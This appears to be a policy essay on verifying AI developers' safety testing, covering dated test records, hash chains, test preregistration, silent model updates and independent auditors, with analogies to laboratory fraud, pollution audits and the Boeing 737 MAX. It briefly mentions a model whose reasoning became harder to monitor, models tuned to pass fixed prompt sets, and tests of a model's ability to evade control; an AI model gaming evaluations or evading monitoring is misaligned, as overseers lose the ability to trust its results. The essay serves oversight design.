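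Lawsuits could cost companies much more than fines under SB 53. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm allegedly caused by its chatbot. Florida's suit, filed shortly before the company was expected to seek a share listing, named chief executive Sam Altman personally, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. An executive may worry more about personal liability than about a fine the company would pay.

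Private groups cannot seek SB 53's penalty, but they can still sue. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask for a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups want to halt further development of the companies' models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That would cost the companies far more than any fine discussed here, but judges are unlikely to grant such a sweeping order. Private plaintiffs must also show that the conduct they challenge caused them to lose money or property, which may be difficult for campaigners worried about a future catastrophe.

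The evidence on investors is mixed. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The advocacy groups quote an amended filing from November 2026 in which Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the insurance industry could cover. Anthropic had a strong legal reason to state this plainly because it might list its shares.

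The same warning points to a weakness in relying on lawsuits and investors, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and its shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. If an accident caused $2 trillion in damage and the developer was worth $500 billion, three-quarters of the harm would fall on other people, and a developer or investor considering only their own finances would ignore that share. This is partly why legislators impose safety duties in advance.

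Years of general public warnings from these companies' own executives also do not seem to have deterred investors. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of that money probably arrived before the July attack, so the total does not show how investors reacted to the attack.

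Unlike the other pressures, whistleblowers mainly affect the chance of detection. If they raised that chance from 30% to 90% in the example, the expected penalty would triple. In California, it would still be only $450,000 for one violation, but under EU rules it could rise from $225 million to $675 million. The AI Office has set up a tool for whistleblowers, as Mätzler notes, so it is better placed than California to turn an employee's tip into a serious financial threat. There appears to be no public case yet of an employee's report leading to action over a late evaluation under either law.

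## What must a record contain to prove that a test was done in time?

If an employee reports that a developer finished its biology tests after release, an official needs records that can confirm or disprove the claim. The developer's final report is weak evidence by itself, because the people accused of testing late may have written it. American regulators faced this problem in the 1970s with a laboratory that tested chemicals on rats.

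### The laboratory that made up its data

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) was an Illinois contract laboratory that ran animal studies on drugs, pesticides and other chemicals for the companies behind them, according to an indictment by the Special October 1980 Grand Jury. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of the total at private American laboratories.

The laboratory's finished reports on PCBs, industrial chemicals sold by Monsanto, looked rigorous even though wild rats had got into the rooms during the studies and bred with the laboratory's animals. Staff replaced dead rats with live ones without saying so. An assistant toxicologist later testified that for some periods there were no records of the rats' weights, and that Paul Wright, who directed the work, made up the missing numbers.

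Some of the alleged fraud concerned dates. IBT had reported that a study of an antibacterial ingredient used in soap lasted 24 months, although many of the rats had been in it for much less time. The indictment also accused Wright of backdating the study by two years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the ingredient based on IBT's reports. It began to look closely at the laboratory only in 1976, after finding inconsistent data in one study. In 1983 a federal court convicted Wright and two colleagues of fraud.

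### What Good Laboratory Practice added

The FDA issued rules on Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in response to what it found in laboratories in the 1970s, and the rules took effect in June 1979, according to *Part I*, the agency's background page on its inspections. The rules appear in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016).

Each study needs a written plan that covers its purpose, methods, measurements and statistics. A named study director signs and dates the plan, and that date counts as the start of the study. The director can change the plan later, but must record the reason and sign and date the change.

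Staff must date and sign each piece of data on the day they enter it, and any correction must leave the original entry readable. The laboratory keeps the raw data (the original worksheets, notes and instrument readings) so that someone else can reconstruct the report. For studies that last more than four weeks, the laboratory also keeps a sample of each batch of the substance it tested.

A quality-assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, inspects the work and signs a statement with the dates of its inspections. The unit also keeps a master schedule that lists every study in the laboratory with its start date and current status. An inspector can use the schedule to find studies that began but never produced a report.

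Under Good Laboratory Practice, a study is complete when the study director signs the final report, which may be months after the last measurement. The dated raw data show when the measurements ended. Recording both dates for AI evaluations would help the EU's AI Office distinguish late testing from late reporting.

The original rules were written for records kept in ink. In 1997 the FDA added rules for electronic records, known as 21 CFR Part 11. One of them, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controls for closed systems*, requires secure audit trails in which the computer records when someone creates, changes or deletes an entry. Changes must not hide the earlier entry. An employee who wants to backdate a result therefore has to get around the computer's clock as well as type a false date.

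### The fields of an AI test record

The table below adapts these rules to an imaginary biology test of a model that the developer releases on day 60.

| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fingerprint of the weights, plus system prompt, filters and tools | The developer could test one version and sell another |
| Test set and settings | 200 virology questions, version 3; length limit; tools allowed | Nobody could repeat the test |
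| Safeguards | Off | A reader could mistake a good filter for a harmless model |
| Attempts | 10 per question | The developer could understate what a persistent user would get |
| Time | Began day 43, 09:00; ended day 45, 17:30 | Nobody could check the deadline |
| Evaluator | Name, employer and role | Nobody would be answerable for errors |
| Raw outputs | All 2,000 answers | Nobody could check the scoring |
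| Threshold | Above 50% requires stronger safeguards; set on day 30 | The developer could move the threshold after seeing the score |
| Decision | Day 57: release with stronger safeguards; signed by the head of safety | Nobody could tell whether the result mattered |

The number of attempts can greatly change a test's result. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred, though a developer could truthfully say that it fails 95% of the time.

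The developer should also keep a copy of the exact model it tested, as a toxicology laboratory keeps a sample of the chemical. If somebody later doubts the score, rerunning the test requires the model itself, not just a description of the version.

Public records fall far short of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers to decide what a test report should contain, then built a tool that gathers published results in a common format. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a basic rerun, such as the maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers supplied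 none.

Most of these results come from ordinary benchmarks, so the figures may not hold for dangerous-capability tests. Some developers may also have published their settings in documents that the tool didn't collect. But other records of safety testing have similar gaps. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About three-quarters had safety-specific fields in their documentation, but these often gave general warnings without describing how the model was tested.

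Evaluation Cards would not prove that a test met its deadline, even if developers filled in every field. Reuel and colleagues leave out many decisions made before and during a run, such as pilot tests and commitments about the method, because these seldom appear in published reports. They expect other systems to record those decisions.

### Recording judgement calls

A record can list every setting and still leave out a choice that determines the result, such as how to score refusals. Suppose a model gets 100 dangerous questions, answers 40 correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses the other 30. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. If the threshold for requiring safeguards is 50%, the developer must add them only under the second scoring rule.

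Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that OpenAI chose to count refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. This was the cautious option, since a model that refuses may well know the answer. OpenAI disclosed the choice but did not distinguish it from purely technical decisions in the system card. OpenAI also released Astra after finding its reasoning harder to monitor, and relied on the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests would not have settled whether that was acceptable.

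Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such judgements. Developers would record what they decided at each point and why, but would be free to decide as they saw fit. Officials could then see, for example, that one company treats refusals differently from all the others.

The proposal would work best if developers recorded the scoring rule before they saw the score. Someone who justifies the rule afterwards may be sincere, but they already know which rule would allow the launch.

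### How a hash fixes a record in time

A developer can prove that a record existed on a certain date without showing it to anyone. It uses a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

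To commit to a record, the developer adds a long random number to it, calculates the fingerprint and sends only the fingerprint to an outsider, who notes the date. Months later, the developer hands over the record and the random number. The outsider repeats the calculation, and if the fingerprints match, the record has not changed since the developer committed to it.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a rival that could predict everything in the record except a whole-number score from 0 to 100 could calculate all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls the secrecy that the random number provides "hiding", and uses "binding" to mean that the developer cannot later produce a different record with the same fingerprint.

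A hash chain links many records together by calculating each new fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Write each entry as a four-digit number, with the day followed by the percentage. Then multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the entry, divide by 997 and keep the remainder:

new fingerprint = (31 × previous fingerprint + entry) mod 997

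The chain starts from zero. For the log's second entry, 31 × 59 + 4,558 = 6,387, which leaves a remainder of 405.

| Log entry | As a number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30: threshold set at 50% | 3050 | 59 | 59 |
| Day 45: first version scores 58% | 4558, later altered to 4548 | 405 | 395 |
| Day 52: retrained version scores 46% | 5246 | 852 | 542 |

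On day 70, somebody changes the first version's score from 58% to 48%, so that it appears never to have crossed the threshold. This changes the fingerprint for day 45, which changes the fingerprint for day 52, although nobody edited that day's entry. A regulator that received the fingerprint 852 on day 52 can see that the log no longer matches it. With only 997 possible fingerprints, a forger could find a false log that also ended in 852, but this is not feasible with a real hash function.

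The chain offers little protection if the developer keeps all the fingerprints itself, because the developer could recalculate the whole column and present a false log ending in 542 that looked consistent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that outsiders still have to trust an organisation if it runs the log that monitors it. The developer therefore has to give each new fingerprint to someone else, such as a regulator or a timestamping service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for grant evaluation, combining a timestamp from a trusted authority with a log in which outsiders can detect deleted or altered entries.

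A fingerprint lodged on day 52 proves that the record existed by then and has not changed since. This is useful evidence that the developer met a day-60 deadline, but it doesn't prove that the results are real, because invented data, such as Wright's rat weights, would also produce a valid fingerprint.

The fingerprint from day 30 also does not prove that the developer chose its threshold before seeing results. The developer might have secretly run the test on day 25 and then picked a threshold that suited the results. An outside evaluator could prevent this by withholding some of the questions until the developer has submitted its plan.

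### Registering tests in advance

A log can be accurate and unaltered but leave out the tests that went badly. Suppose a model is more dangerous than the threshold allows, but random variation gives each run a 20% chance of producing an acceptable score. A developer that runs the test five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one acceptable result, which it could report as if it were the only one. Something similar happened at IBT when Monsanto found one set of PCB results less favourable than it had hoped and arranged for the laboratory to repeat some of the studies.

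Registration makes missing results visible. Before starting a test, the developer would file a plan with a regulator, which would assign the test a number. For each numbered test, the developer would eventually have to report a result or give a dated explanation of why it cancelled the test. If a developer registered 12 tests and reported only ten results, anyone with access to the register could ask about the other two.

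*Reproducibility* (2025) argues for adopting this practice in AI research, where publication venues do not require it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points researchers who study how much a model helps people to existing registries and templates from economics, psychology and medicine. Few researchers seem to have followed such advice. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to a registered plan in their cards, and found it empty for every benchmark they covered.

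Registration is also useful when a developer corrects a problem and retests. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, fixed the data, scoring rules and stopping point in advance, limited the number of modifications to the system, and kept every failed attempt. It also ruled out treating a test set as independent evidence once the researchers had used it to adjust the system. By the same logic, the 46% score in the example above is weaker evidence of safety if the developer retrained the model on the questions it had answered on day 45.

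Registering a plan does not ensure that anyone follows it. For *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), researchers registered their method and decision rules with an outside archive before an experiment with sixty training runs. They had planned to wait for all sixty to finish before evaluating any, but their software evaluated each one as it finished. They also corrected an error in a denominator after seeing the outcomes, and some of the records needed to check the work were missing. The researchers disclosed all this, so readers can compare what they did with the plan, but a developer with a launch at stake might disclose less.

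A developer could also run tests privately and register only the ones it expected to pass. Regulators could make this harder by requiring a registered result for every test named in the developer's safety framework. Records of computing use might reveal unregistered runs, although a short test would be easy to miss among thousands of ordinary jobs.

### Changes after release

A record of the model tested on day 45 loses much of its value if customers are using something different by day 90. In *Silent Updates* (2026), Abraham and Bucknall examine changes that materially affect what users get but have no matching public disclosure. For example, the developer may leave the weights alone but change the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a filter, or the rules for choosing which model answers a question.

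They scored nine developers on 29 questions about version names, change notices, safety evaluations and related matters, and seven hosting services on four separate questions. One person scored them using public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

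Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model described in the safety report. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that it had evaluated and that customers could select. But some of its dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal versions, including ones with safeguards removed.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 used general names such as "gpt-5-thinking" and did not specify which dated version had produced the results, although customers could select a dated version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. A customer who read a safety report at the start of that period and relied on the name could later have been using a very different model.

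Abraham and Bucknall could see only public evidence, so a developer with a low score may still have good internal records. A regulator with access to those records might be able to match the versions easily. Abraham and Bucknall also found that one hosting service, Replicate, already identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names, but the example suggests that precise identification is practical.

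One proposal would replace vague terms like "material change" with three categories of change. A large shift in test scores, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Changes to components such as filters, tools or the computing power spent on each answer would require the developer to disclose them within a fixed period. The proposal's numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

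These triggers would have simplified the dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI would have had to disclose any extra computing power used for each answer, and to re-evaluate Pro if its test scores had risen far enough.

The component trigger looks easiest to enforce, because a developer knows when it changes a filter. The other triggers depend on running more tests, and Abraham and Bucknall accept that developers could tune their models to behave well on the chosen prompts. Independent checks would help, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that forbid or may discourage outside benchmarking. The proposal therefore includes legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing.

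### Secrets, hazards and cost

A hash of the model partly addresses developers' reasonable objection that detailed records would expose trade secrets. *IMMACULATE* (2026) suggests that a provider publish a fingerprint of its model at deployment, which ties the provider to that model while keeping the weights confidential.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its operator should not be able to look into. The developer loads the model weights and the auditor loads the test questions. Neither sees what the other loaded, so the developer cannot train the model on the questions. The hardware signs a result that includes fingerprints of the weights and code. Both sides still have to trust the hardware's maker.

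Records of biology and cyber tests also contain material that could help an attacker. A developer can calculate a separate fingerprint for each field, then reveal the date and model version while keeping the questions and answers secret. But it still has to store the dangerous answers, and an archive of a model's best advice on pathogens would be an attractive target for thieves. Under GLP, only authorised staff may enter a laboratory's archives, but AI developers would need much stronger protection against remote attackers.

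A short test needs little storage. *IMMACULATE* estimates that a log of the model's internal scores for each possible next word would need about one kilobyte per token (a word or part of a word). If the 2,000 answers in the example averaged 1,000 tokens each, the log would take up about two gigabytes. Tests in which an agent works for hours would need more. The larger burden would probably fall on skilled staff, who would have to write plans, explain changes and answer questions just before a launch.

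Similar complaints followed the laboratory rules. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings Post Conference Report* (1979) includes a question about how much GLP had added to the cost of toxicology studies. The FDA later acknowledged in guidance that critics had argued some readings of Part 11, including its audit-trail requirement, would greatly increase costs and discourage innovation. In 1987 the FDA amended the GLP rules on quality assurance, study plans and the samples laboratories had to keep, after concluding from experience that it could do so without compromising data quality. AI regulators could start with a few fields, such as the model version, start and end dates, threshold and decision, and require the rest only for tests that affect the decision to release a model.

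### Records made for show

A company may fill in every field and still learn nothing about whether its model is safe. ENSSER, a European network of scientists, objects that GLP does not guarantee the scientific quality of a study. It also complains that governments responded to the IBT scandal with a quality-management system instead of independent testing. GLP can show that a laboratory followed its plan, but the plan may have been poor. An AI developer could likewise keep perfect records of a biology test that was too easy to be informative.

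Detailed records can also make staff less candid. An engineer who knows that the Attorney General may read her notes has a reason not to write that a test looks inadequate. The GLP rules deal with this by letting FDA inspectors copy most study records but not the quality-assurance unit's notes on the problems it found. That may encourage the unit to be frank, but it also keeps some of the most useful evidence from inspectors.

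The FDA's Part 11 rules did not prevent fraud at Able Laboratories, an American drug maker. The company passed several FDA inspections before officials uncovered large-scale falsification in May 2005, eight years after the FDA introduced the rules, according to Chromatography Online (2025). The fraud centred on the software that stored the company's laboratory results. Regulated laboratories must now review the audit trails in such software on screen instead of relying on paper printouts. For AI tests, an inspector could rescore a few randomly chosen results from the stored answers, which would be more likely to expose invented data than checking that every field had an entry.

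## Can independent auditors make the reports reliable?

A dishonest developer can invent a complete and properly dated record, so somebody outside the company has to check it. Under most arrangements lawmakers have set up for AI, the developer would choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who reports that the biology tests finished late may lose next year's contract to a more lenient one. This can bias reports even if nobody offers a bribe, because lenient auditors get more of the work over time.

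Bond ratings have the same problem, because the company selling a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with another paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The paper also reports a randomized trial of a remedy on factories in India.

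### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

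Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try different rules on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

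Near the end of the trial, the colleges made similar back-checks at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They found that 56% of readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85%. The auditors had therefore passed roughly two-thirds of the readings that should have failed. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant.

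Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore does not seem to come from better auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. It did use those penalties, and had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial. Truthful audits might have much less effect where the worst penalty is small, as it is for a single violation of SB 53.

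The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show whether random assignment or the central pool would have worked alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part needs the others. For example, if the plant still chooses its auditor, an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even when someone back-checks the readings. They also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped.

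The new rules did not get more plants to file. About 70% of the plants under the new rules submitted a report in each year, compared with 74% of the other plants in the first year and 64% in the second, and chance could explain both differences. Some of the plants that didn't file had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them. An AI regulator that appointed good auditors would still need someone to follow up with developers who hadn't submitted their reports.

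Plants also knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so they could have run their pollution controls harder that day. Similarly, a developer could give outside testers a more cautious version of its model than the one it plans to sell.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation oversight relies on manufacturers much more directly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, check on its behalf whether aircraft designs meet its requirements.

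Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, contributed to both crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. According to AirInsight, the committee documented several cases in which authorized representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler reports that in some instances, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

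The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, also found that the arrangement did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing struggled to balance this oversight with their own certification work, which made it harder for them to catch what the representatives had missed.

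Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX until the FAA certified it, a far stricter condition than anything in SB 53. Certification did not prevent the crashes, because the FAA approved software it did not properly understand. An official who receives an AI developer's report the day before a launch could easily make the same mistake.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX, but that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Developers face a similar difficulty under AI laws when they add powerful tools to an old model and have to decide whether the result is "substantially modified".

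This evidence is weaker than the trial in Gujarat because it has no comparison group. The inspector general describes the FAA's historical safety record as excellent, and the FAA achieved part of that record while delegating work to manufacturers. The inquiries still show in detail how a company's employees can learn about a problem without the regulator hearing of it.

### Checking compliance or repeating the test

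Boeing apparently followed the certification process, so an auditor who checked only for compliance would have found no violation. An AI auditor who checks only whether a developer followed the required process could likewise reach a reassuring conclusion about a dangerous model.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to finish a biology test at least 14 days before release, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 50%. The developer finishes 15 days before release and records a score of 46%. A compliance auditor reads the logs, interviews the staff and confirms that the developer kept its promise. An outside evaluator then repeats the test with better prompts and gets 62%. The auditor's conclusion is correct, but customers are using a model that needs stronger safeguards.

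A compliance audit can show when the developer finished the original test, which repeating the test cannot do. It is also easier to arrange, because the auditor mainly needs records and interviews and may not need to use the model.

In Gujarat, the auditors measured pollution and other people then repeated some of the measurements. The trial is therefore more direct evidence for repeating evaluations than for reviewing documents. A compliance auditor for an AI developer could likewise rerun a random sample of the recorded tests on a saved copy of the model.

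The sample would probably have to exceed the 20% used in Gujarat. If each result has an independent 20% chance of being back-checked, the chance of checking at least one falsified result is 89% when an auditor falsifies ten, but only 36% when an auditor falsifies two. A developer may need to hide only one or two bad results to launch a model, so it would be safer to repeat every test used to decide whether the model needed safeguards.

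### Yearly audits in Illinois

The Illinois audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer retains the auditor, who must have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the auditor must be free of financial conflicts. This presumably bars the auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the audit fee is still a financial conflict unless someone other than the developer pays it.

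Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes a duty to audit compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, plus an assessment of the company's internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says auditors will examine model risks and mitigations. If DLA Piper's narrower description is right, an auditor might never check whether the developer published its transparency report on time. None of these descriptions clearly requires the auditor to repeat a dangerous-capability test.

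The audit report describes any failure to comply and makes recommendations. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and send them to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Illinois therefore gives the public much more information than the EU does. But the audit is annual, so it can come long after a release. If a developer launched a model on February 1, 2028, with its tests unfinished, and the auditor reported in mid-December, customers might not find out until January 2029, after using the model for about eleven months.

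### Voluntary verification in California

California came close to requiring audits in 2025. An amendment described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) would have required yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The same draft would have made developers publish when they gave outside testers access before release, how much access they gave, and any limits on what those testers could disclose. The final law dropped the audits and, on outside testing, requires developers to report only how far outside evaluators took part.

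SB 813, one of two bills about auditors that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to develop the criteria and procedures, according to the bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An organization can accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying extra for a clean report, though the developer can still hire a different organization the next year.

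SB 813 does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but need not report what it found at particular companies. If someone later sues over harm caused by a model, a court can treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive. This gives developers a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to prefer a lenient auditor, whose report they could show to a jury.

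The companion bill, AB 1405 (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which an unregistered person can't offer or conduct the audits the bill covers. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. The auditor gives the report to the company it audited, not to the state.

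Lawmakers weakened one of AB 1405's protections before passing the bill. An earlier version would have barred auditors from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could apparently start negotiating the day after signing the report.

The two laws together regulate who may audit, but the state can't use either of them to block a release.

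### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company while it develops a model. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In early December, the most important terms were still unconfirmed, including who would select the evaluators, whether they could publish without permission and whether the companies could remove them.

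Embedded evaluators could see problems a yearly auditor would miss. Someone present on the day a hacking test fails can ask for the logs before the company has written its report. Evaluators could also check the model during internal use, before any deadline under SB 53 applies.

But embedded evaluators may come to identify with the people they sit beside. Duflo and colleagues cite research arguing that auditors cannot stay impartial once they become deeply involved in their clients' interests. Boeing's representatives also worked inside the company they were checking. An embedded evaluator would at least not be employed by the developer, which matters if the evaluator's employer doesn't depend on the developer for money. Rotating evaluators regularly might also help, although Gujarat's three-year limit did not by itself prevent false reports.

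California may eventually make the practice mandatory. Newsom asked experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations he announced in November.

### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The EU Code comes closest to requiring outside evaluators to repeat or extend the developer's tests. But each developer that signs it chooses its own evaluators and decides whether an alarming result, from their tests or its own, should stop the release.

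An evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act would be more independent, because the Commission can appoint its own experts and the developer could not choose a lenient evaluator. This makes it the closest legal counterpart to the Gujarat trial. But the Commission uses this power case by case, so most releases may never be evaluated this way.

| Arrangement | Who appoints and pays | Access | Who sees the findings | Can a bad finding stop a release? |
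|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois yearly audit | Developer appoints and presumably pays | Set by the Act; details unconfirmed | State officials and the public, with redactions | No such rule confirmed |
| California SB 813 | Developer appoints if it wishes, and may pay | By agreement | Developer; no general duty to publish | No |
| California AB 1405 | Company being audited appoints and presumably pays | By agreement | Company being audited | No |
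| Embedded evaluators | Unconfirmed | Inside the company; details unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| EU Code external evaluation | Developer appoints and usually pays | Enough for an adequate evaluation | AI Office, through the Model Report | Only if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
| EU Article 92 evaluation | Commission appoints and presumably pays | Commission can demand it | Commission | Not automatically; the Commission can restrict a model |

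### Would a common fund be enough?

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business. She wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

A pool would resolve only part of the conflict. METR's need for good relationships with developers affected its 2026 risk report even though the developers did not pay for it. An evaluator with a guaranteed salary can also do little if the developer refuses it access to the model, whereas the plants in Gujarat could not turn away the auditor they were assigned. The pool would therefore work better if a regulator also chose the evaluators and the law gave them a right of access.

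More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. According to Jefferson Public Radio's description of the letter, companies would still choose the groups. But if three groups test the same model and publish separately, a lenient one may stand out, which would partly serve as a back-check.

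### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

Illinois law, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for checking whether a company keeps reliable records, but there is no equally settled method for judging whether a test of a model's ability to evade control was good enough.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly for this reason. It called the register "premature" and warned that registering auditors without clear standards would produce inconsistent audits and distrust, according to Citizen Portal's account of a hearing. The Chamber represents businesses that would face the audits, but its point is fair, because customers could mistake a registration number for proof of skill.

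State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, wants countries and AI companies to create standards committees. His law requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This seems a reasonable way to start, provided the engineers don't steer the standards towards tests their models already pass. Lawmakers can also require simple checks without waiting for a theory of good evaluation. For example, an auditor can already compare a test's date with the model's release date.

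The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues write in their guidelines that proper evaluation requires specialists in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and that audits should also examine incentives inside the company. Few firms could supply all of this today. Illinois will require its first audits two years earlier than the abandoned California amendment would have, although only a handful of large developers will need auditors. A legal duty would also give people a more reliable reason to enter the field than voluntary testing has.

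### Security and delay

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders the same access as their own safety staff. Each additional person could leak a secret or lose a password, and an evaluator's laptop may be easier to attack than the company's network. Evaluators could reduce the risk by working only on the developer's machines, which suits the embedded model. Under SB 813, cybersecurity lapses are also grounds for considering whether to revoke a verification organisation's designation.

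Outside tests can delay a launch, particularly if the evaluators find a problem and the developer has to retrain the model. Starting the tests during training would help, but evaluators would still need to check the final version. A compliance audit after release doesn't delay the launch, which may have made the requirement easier for Illinois lawmakers to pass, but it can only discourage developers from testing late in the future.

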